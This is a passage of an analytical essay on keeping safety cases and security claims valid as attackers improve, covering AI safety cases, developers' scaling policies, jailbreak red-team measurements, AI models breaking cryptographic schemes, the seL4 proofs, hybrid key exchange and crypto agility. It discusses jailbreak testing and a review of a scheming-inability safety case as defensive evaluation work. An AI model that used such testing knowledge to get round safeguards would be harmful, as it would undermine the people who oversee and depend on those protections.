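Engineers who work on systems that change after release have proposed updating safety cases automatically. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli with the term "dynamic safety case". UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to choose measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

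*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI models, which developers continually retrain and connect to new tools. Each piece of evidence has a date and a system version, and certain measurements trigger an alert when they pass a set level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that any working safety case also specify what should prompt a new assessment, such as a jump in capability or new threat intelligence. The case should state the limits within which it applies, including the model version and how people use the model.

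Stating the limits of a test result in the safety case would address much of the trouble with old records. A developer could write, for example, "Our testers needed at least 20 hours to find a jailbreak, using the tools available in June 2026", and promise to repeat the test if anyone found one in under ten hours or a new model was much better at finding them. A reader in December could then check whether either had happened.

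Choosing what to measure is harder for attacks on AI models than for self-driving cars. A company that runs self-driving cars can count near misses and will usually hear about collisions. Successful attackers try to stay unnoticed, so a lack of recorded incidents may mean that the developer's monitoring is poor. A count of known attacks is therefore less useful than a measurement of what attackers could do, such as how long the developer's own red team takes to succeed with the newest tools.

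### What developers' policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, comes closest to setting a fixed timetable. The company must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

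These triggers all concern Anthropic's own models. If another company released a model that was excellent at finding jailbreaks, the policy would not require a separate analysis, and Anthropic might not report the effect on its safeguards until its next regular report. In the meantime, Anthropic promises to keep assessing jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It also promises classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, but that minimum does not rise when attackers improve. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its broader standard but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

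AI models can improve a lot in six months. Their scores on Irregular's hardest hacking tests rose suddenly within the second half of 2025, so two reports six months apart could have fallen on either side of the rise. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval for testing its models' abilities, and the company finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That was a drawback because a rushed test has a lower detection probability.

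The same revision dropped a safety buffer. Anthropic had intended its tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous, but found that it could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase. The buffer was also small, less than three bits in cryptographers' terms. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an example, counting better algorithms as well as more computing. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. Google DeepMind (2025) leaves room differently, by applying some safeguards before a model reaches the threshold that calls for them.

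OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is the right way to read a failed attempt, and it would be useful for every claim that a model lacks a capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a revision of the framework after the Astra findings.

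In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of training run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Anthropic's policy sets no expiry date for a Risk Report. A new report is due within six months, but permission to keep a model in service does not lapse if that report is late or if attackers have become too strong for the previous report's conclusions to hold.

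### Can a case that keeps changing support a decision?

An executive might object that a safety case under constant revision is useless to her, because she has to decide whether to release a product that customers will build on for years, and the case's conclusion may be withdrawn next month. Frequent tests will also produce false alarms. If each monthly test has a 10 percent chance of wrongly showing too much risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72 percent. Clymer and colleagues worry that overcautious tests would be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

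A reviewer can approve a release on conditions, even if she is not convinced that the safeguards will hold for years, as long as she believes the company will notice if they weaken and can act before the danger becomes too great. Clymer and colleagues' safety case takes this approach. It forecasts risk only a month ahead and commits the developer to correcting any problem within that month. The conditions can stay the same for years while the test results change. False alarms also matter less if the company first responds to an alarm by investigating it. OpenAI's framework already combines cheap, frequent tests with rarer and more thorough ones, and the company could use the results of the cheap tests to decide when to run the thorough ones.

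Conditional approval works only if the developer really will restrict or withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues list the commercial pressure against this as a defeater, and the simulated experts in Barrett and colleagues' study gave it a 67 percent chance of holding. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, but only after the US government intervened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The version that replaced it in February 2026 commits Anthropic to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The executive has much less reason to approve a model on a condition that has no definite consequence.

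Conditional approval is impossible for a model whose weights are public. Goemans and colleagues accept that a case for such a model needs more foresight. The developer would have to argue at release that the model will be safe against every attacker who might ever use it, which is close to claiming that it has no flaws.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Older industries also attach conditions to approval. Nuclear operators in many countries carry out a full safety review about every ten years. Aviation regulators can order airlines to inspect every aircraft of a type after a fault appears in one. Airlines must replace some engine parts after a number of flights set by the manufacturer, even if the parts look sound.

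Engineers can set such a limit because metal fatigue builds up with use in a way they can measure in a laboratory. Nobody can count attackers' progress the way airlines count flights. Attackers can also study a published defence and look for ways around a repair, whereas publishing a reactor's design does not make earthquakes stronger, and a fault in an aircraft does not adapt when an airline repairs it.

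Standards also tell engineers in these industries how much work is enough. DO-178C, for example, sets more demanding requirements for aircraft software whose failure would be more serious. Barrett and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for the most advanced AI models, so each developer decides for itself when to stop testing. OpenAI thinks safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This would be hard even if the models stayed the same, because attackers would still become stronger.

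This has happened in aviation. Until September 2001, airlines generally trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because most earlier hijackers had wanted to land and negotiate. The hijackers of 11 September intended to crash the aircraft, so training based on the record of earlier hijackings was wrong for this attack. Regulators soon required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors.

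## How confidence can be rebuilt after a jump

Airlines that fitted reinforced cockpit doors no longer had to guess what a hijacker planned to do with the aircraft, because the door would keep him out regardless. Relying on the door still means assuming that the danger is outside the cockpit. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

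Owners of ciphers, programs and AI models have similar options after attackers become stronger. They can ask attackers of the new strength to test the system again, prove that some attacks are impossible, combine systems that are unlikely to fail together, or make the system easy to replace. None of these options relies on the old record, but each requires its own assumptions.

### Testing the testers

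A re-test by stronger attackers is good evidence only if they would probably have found a flaw had there been one. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 49 cryptographic schemes with known practical attacks. The models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes within a time limit.

Claude Mythos 5 did best, breaking 42 of the 49. If it were also 86 percent likely to find a flaw in a new scheme that had one, its failure to break the scheme would lower a buyer's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to about 6. That drop is probably too large, because about a fifth of each model's successes exploited mistakes in the sample code rather than the design. Without those successes, Mythos 5's rate is about two in three, and its failure would lower the buyer's estimate only to 12 percent.

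The models may also have remembered some of the published attacks. To check for this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. An efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Several models broke some version of the task, but none found the better of the two published methods. Mythos 5 failed the easiest version but solved two harder ones, so a single failed attempt can be largely bad luck.

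None of the five models broke SIKE, although people had broken it four years earlier. The buyer would therefore learn very little from their failure to break another scheme of the same kind, however well the models do on average. He should check how often the testers succeed on known flaws of the kind he is worried about.

The models had found the right weakness on most of the tasks they failed, but ran out of time to turn it into a working attack. Someone told only that a scheme had "resisted" would not know that the tester might have needed just one more day.

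### What AI laboratories could report

In its assessment of the lattice papers, CIRG urged AI laboratories to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. A buyer could then estimate the detection probability instead of guessing it from the laboratory's reputation. Suppose a laboratory reports that it spent $200,000 on three lines of attack against a scheme and found nothing. It also reports that the same setup found eight of ten known flaws of similar difficulty. The buyer can then use a detection probability of about 0.8 for those three lines of attack, but not for others, which the laboratory has not tried.

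A laboratory can still mislead people by choosing which failed attacks to publish. For example, it might report the scheme it attacked for a month and leave out the ones it gave up on after an hour. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin, and a laboratory could likewise name its targets and budgets in advance.

Registering targets in advance would make it harder to keep a successful attack secret. If a laboratory names ten targets and later publishes nine clean results, readers will suspect that the tenth failed. People already tried to use the lists in the NSA's December advisory to work out which algorithms were weak. The laboratory could avoid this by giving its full results to a trusted panel and publishing them together after a fixed delay, long enough for owners to replace anything that had failed.

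### The dispute over secrecy

Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure without slower research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (4 December 2026). Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She thinks that cryptography is strong largely because of decades of open research and attack, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

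There is a good case for keeping attack methods secret for a time. Owners may need years to replace a broken cipher, so publishing the method early would help many attackers before most owners could respond. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, adds that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. In late November, CIRG's website set off rumours of a catastrophe just by appearing and promising a statement.

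Goldwasser accepts the need for caution about publishing, so the disagreement is over whether the research should continue. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and Anthropic had been holding off since October, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a rule that it must see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. But in their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing research does not stop adversaries.

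VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work. This seems the best argument for a pause, because a method can't be stolen before someone finds it. The time a pause gains depends on how far behind the rivals are. The Chinese company MiniMax reported practical breaks in November, which is some reason to doubt that the gap is large.

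Evidence also stops accumulating during a pause. A buyer who didn't know about the pause could easily mistake a winter without new breaks for good news.

A rule giving the NSA the first look could also weaken the evidence, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them and may prefer to keep some flaws secret. Suppose a re-test has an 80 percent chance of finding a flaw if one exists, and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that one does. If the testers would publish any break, hearing of none lowers his estimate to 8 percent, but if only one break in four would become public, his estimate falls only to 26 percent.

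Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. Similar safeguards have already blocked honest testing by Fluri and colleagues, who could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5. If independent cryptographers can use only weaker models, their failure to break a scheme is evidence only that it resists weaker attackers. Giving them approved access to stronger models would help, as long as someone other than the laboratories and the NSA had a say in who received it.

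Withholding dangerous attack methods for a fixed period while testing continues seems the best compromise. Reports of testing effort and failed attacks give attackers some help, since they can skip what has already failed, but much less than a working method would.

### What the seL4 proof rules out

A correct proof stays correct when attackers become stronger, and no attacker can exploit a flaw that it rules out. The best-known example in software is the proof for seL4, a small kernel, the core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that the code does what its specification describes. According to the seL4 project, the proof also rules out several classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

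An attacker can still look for a false assumption behind the proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly and that there are no errors in about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. An owner who wants a re-test after a jump in attackers' strength can point the testers at these few places instead of the whole kernel.

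One assumption on the list is known to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model covers every route by which information can travel, but the model leaves out timing. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a class of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work can still affect how quickly later operations run. A hostile program can sometimes use these timing differences to infer another program's secrets.

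The seL4 proof did not cover timing, so Spectre did not contradict it. But anyone who had heard only that seL4 was "proved secure" might have expected it to stop such an attack. The seL4 project warns that a proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted.

Researchers have since tried to extend the proof to cover timing leaks. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that a kernel can prevent these leaks if it can clear the traces one program leaves in the processor before the next one runs. The common processors that Sison's group examined in earlier work had no instruction for clearing many of those traces, so software alone could not close every leak. The group has now helped build an experimental processor with the missing features, and is working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware. The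 new proof will depend on the processor behaving as specified.

Sison also found a gap between seL4's formal specification and the manual that programmers who use seL4 rely on. The developers proved that the code matches the specification, but nobody has yet proved that the specification does everything the manual leads readers to expect.

Proofs of this kind also take a lot of work. *Bugs happen* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein on the cr.yp.to blog, cites a project to verify some software for the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. The project took a large team almost three years and still left one routine in one version unproved. For most large programs, proof is practical only for the parts that matter most.

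### Proofs about cryptography

Most proofs in cryptography are reductions, which depend on a hardness assumption. When attackers become better at mathematics, such a proof remains valid, but the assumption becomes less certain.

Many of the proofs may also contain mistakes. In early 2026 Aumasson asked AI models to look for errors in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT, a leading cryptography conference, and the models found problems in most of them. This was an informal test, and he points out that a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion. But expert reviewers had accepted these papers, so a published proof that no computer has checked deserves less trust than people tend to give it.

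KINDI, a post-quantum scheme submitted to NIST, leaves out a standard but slow safety check because its designers had a proof that the scheme was secure without it. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong and used the error to recover a secret key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published the flaw before.

A computer would probably have caught that error if the designers had written the proof in a form it could check. But such a check would not have detected that a proof covered the wrong property. Aumasson mentions VSH, a hash function whose designers proved that it was hard to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The proof did not address how hard it was to find a text that matched a given fingerprint, which later turned out to be too easy.

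### Hybrids

An owner who can't be sure of any one scheme can use two together. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers agree on one secret using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM, then combine the two secrets into the key that protects their messages. An attacker who breaks only one of the schemes still can't work out the key.

Bernstein favours hybrids mainly because new software has bugs. He supposes that 10 percent of ML-KEM software libraries are exploitable. Even if the elliptic-curve part failed half the time, which he considers a wild exaggeration, it would protect half the users of the bad libraries, so 5 percent of users would be exposed instead of 10. This is a good argument, but multiplying the two figures assumes that the failures are independent.

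A jump in attacker strength can make two parts of a system fail together even if they share no mathematics or code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a large jump in attackers' mathematical ability. Each part's chance of failing is 2 percent without the jump and 40 percent with it, and in either case the two parts fail independently.

| | Chance of this case | A given part fails | Both parts fail |
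|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Jump | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Overall | | 5.8% | 1.6% |

The hybrid fails about once in 60 cases. Multiplying 5.8 percent by itself gives about once in 300, which is too low because nearly all the double failures happen after a jump. The hybrid is still three or four times safer than either part alone, but it helps least after a jump, which is what the owner is most worried about.

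He can reduce the overlap by choosing parts that depend on different kinds of mathematics, as CIRG recommends. Two structured lattice schemes would make a poor pair, since one new idea might break both. Some failures, such as a broken random-number generator or corrupted memory, affect any pair (Ivezic, 2026, *The Hybrid Question*). A quantum computer would also break the elliptic-curve half of today's usual hybrid, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the messages.

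The engineer Uri Blumenthal argued that the elliptic-curve half of hybrid encryption does not protect data that must stay secret after quantum computers arrive. Bernstein replied that each extra year of secrecy has value to a patient or a journalist's source. He also expects early quantum computers to be so expensive that their owners will use them on only a few valuable targets.

Governments disagree about hybrids. Germany recommends them and France strongly recommends them, but Australia does not, and the NSA does not want them in its final systems. In a memo to US civilian agencies, the White House budget office called them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Opponents mainly object to the complexity, since engineers have to maintain two schemes and later remove one. The usual hybrid adds only 32 bytes in each direction to the more than 1,000 that ML-KEM sends alone.

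For key exchange, experience supports using hybrids. Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites. By September 2025, about half of the web connections reaching it used post-quantum key exchange, and practically all of those were hybrids. In July 2026 a researcher described a flaw in one library's ML-KEM code that exposed nearly all of a reused secret key. Ivezic notes that in a hybrid the other half would have stayed intact. An owner who uses a hybrid gets this protection without predicting which half will fail first.

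### Systems that owners can replace quickly

Even a cautious choice of scheme can go wrong. Germany's cybersecurity agency had long listed Classic McEliece, whose basic design dates from 1978, as a conservative alternative to ML-KEM. On 1 October 2026 the agency advised against using the scheme in new products, because researchers had estimated that an attack would take less work than the designers claimed. Nobody had shown a practical attack, but anyone who had built the scheme into equipment now needed a way to change it.

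Engineers call the ability to make such changes crypto agility. NIST defines it as being able to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping them secure and running. Few organisations have managed it so far. AppViewX's *NIST Releases New Report on Crypto-Agility* repeats NIST's example of Triple DES, a strengthened form of the old DES cipher, which took until 2024 to phase out even though AES became a standard in 2001. The US government now wants to finish its post-quantum migration by 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the earlier deadline was 2035.

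Fast replacement can matter more than a low risk of failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one system has a 5 percent chance of being broken during its service life and takes ten years to replace. Another has a 20 percent chance but takes six months. If their owners learn of a break at once, the first system will be exposed for half a year on average (5 percent of ten years), and the second for about five weeks. The first system's risk would have to fall to 1 percent to match the second's average exposure. Nobody could establish a risk that low from a record of failed attacks by weaker attackers, but an owner can measure replacement time by carrying out a replacement as a drill.

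The comparison changes if attackers can keep a break secret. If owners learn of it only after five years, the average exposure is nine months for the first system (a 5 percent chance of fifteen years) and about thirteen months for the second (a 20 percent chance of five and a half years). The first system, which is less likely to be broken, is then the better choice. Being able to replace a system quickly therefore matters most when owners learn of a break early, which is another reason to want strong testers who are free to warn people.

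The owner also needs a different kind of system to switch to. If every approved alternative uses structured lattices, switching between them gives little protection against a new attack on structured lattices. CIRG therefore wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key systems with different designs, even if some are slower or have larger keys.

Supporting several algorithms is also risky, because an attacker may trick two computers into choosing the weakest one they share. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted deliberately weak keys, left over from US export rules of the 1990s, and that an attacker could make some browsers use them. An owner who adds a new algorithm also has to remove the broken one.

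AI developers can replace a safeguard on a model they host much faster than a bank can replace its encryption. They can retrain a classifier in weeks or withdraw the model in a day, so a good warning system may be more useful to them than a precise estimate of how long the safeguard will last.

Replacement can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded or model weights that people have already downloaded, and some equipment can't be updated once it is installed. In these cases the owner has to make the right choice at the start, so a larger security margin or a hybrid is more useful than in a system that can be changed later.
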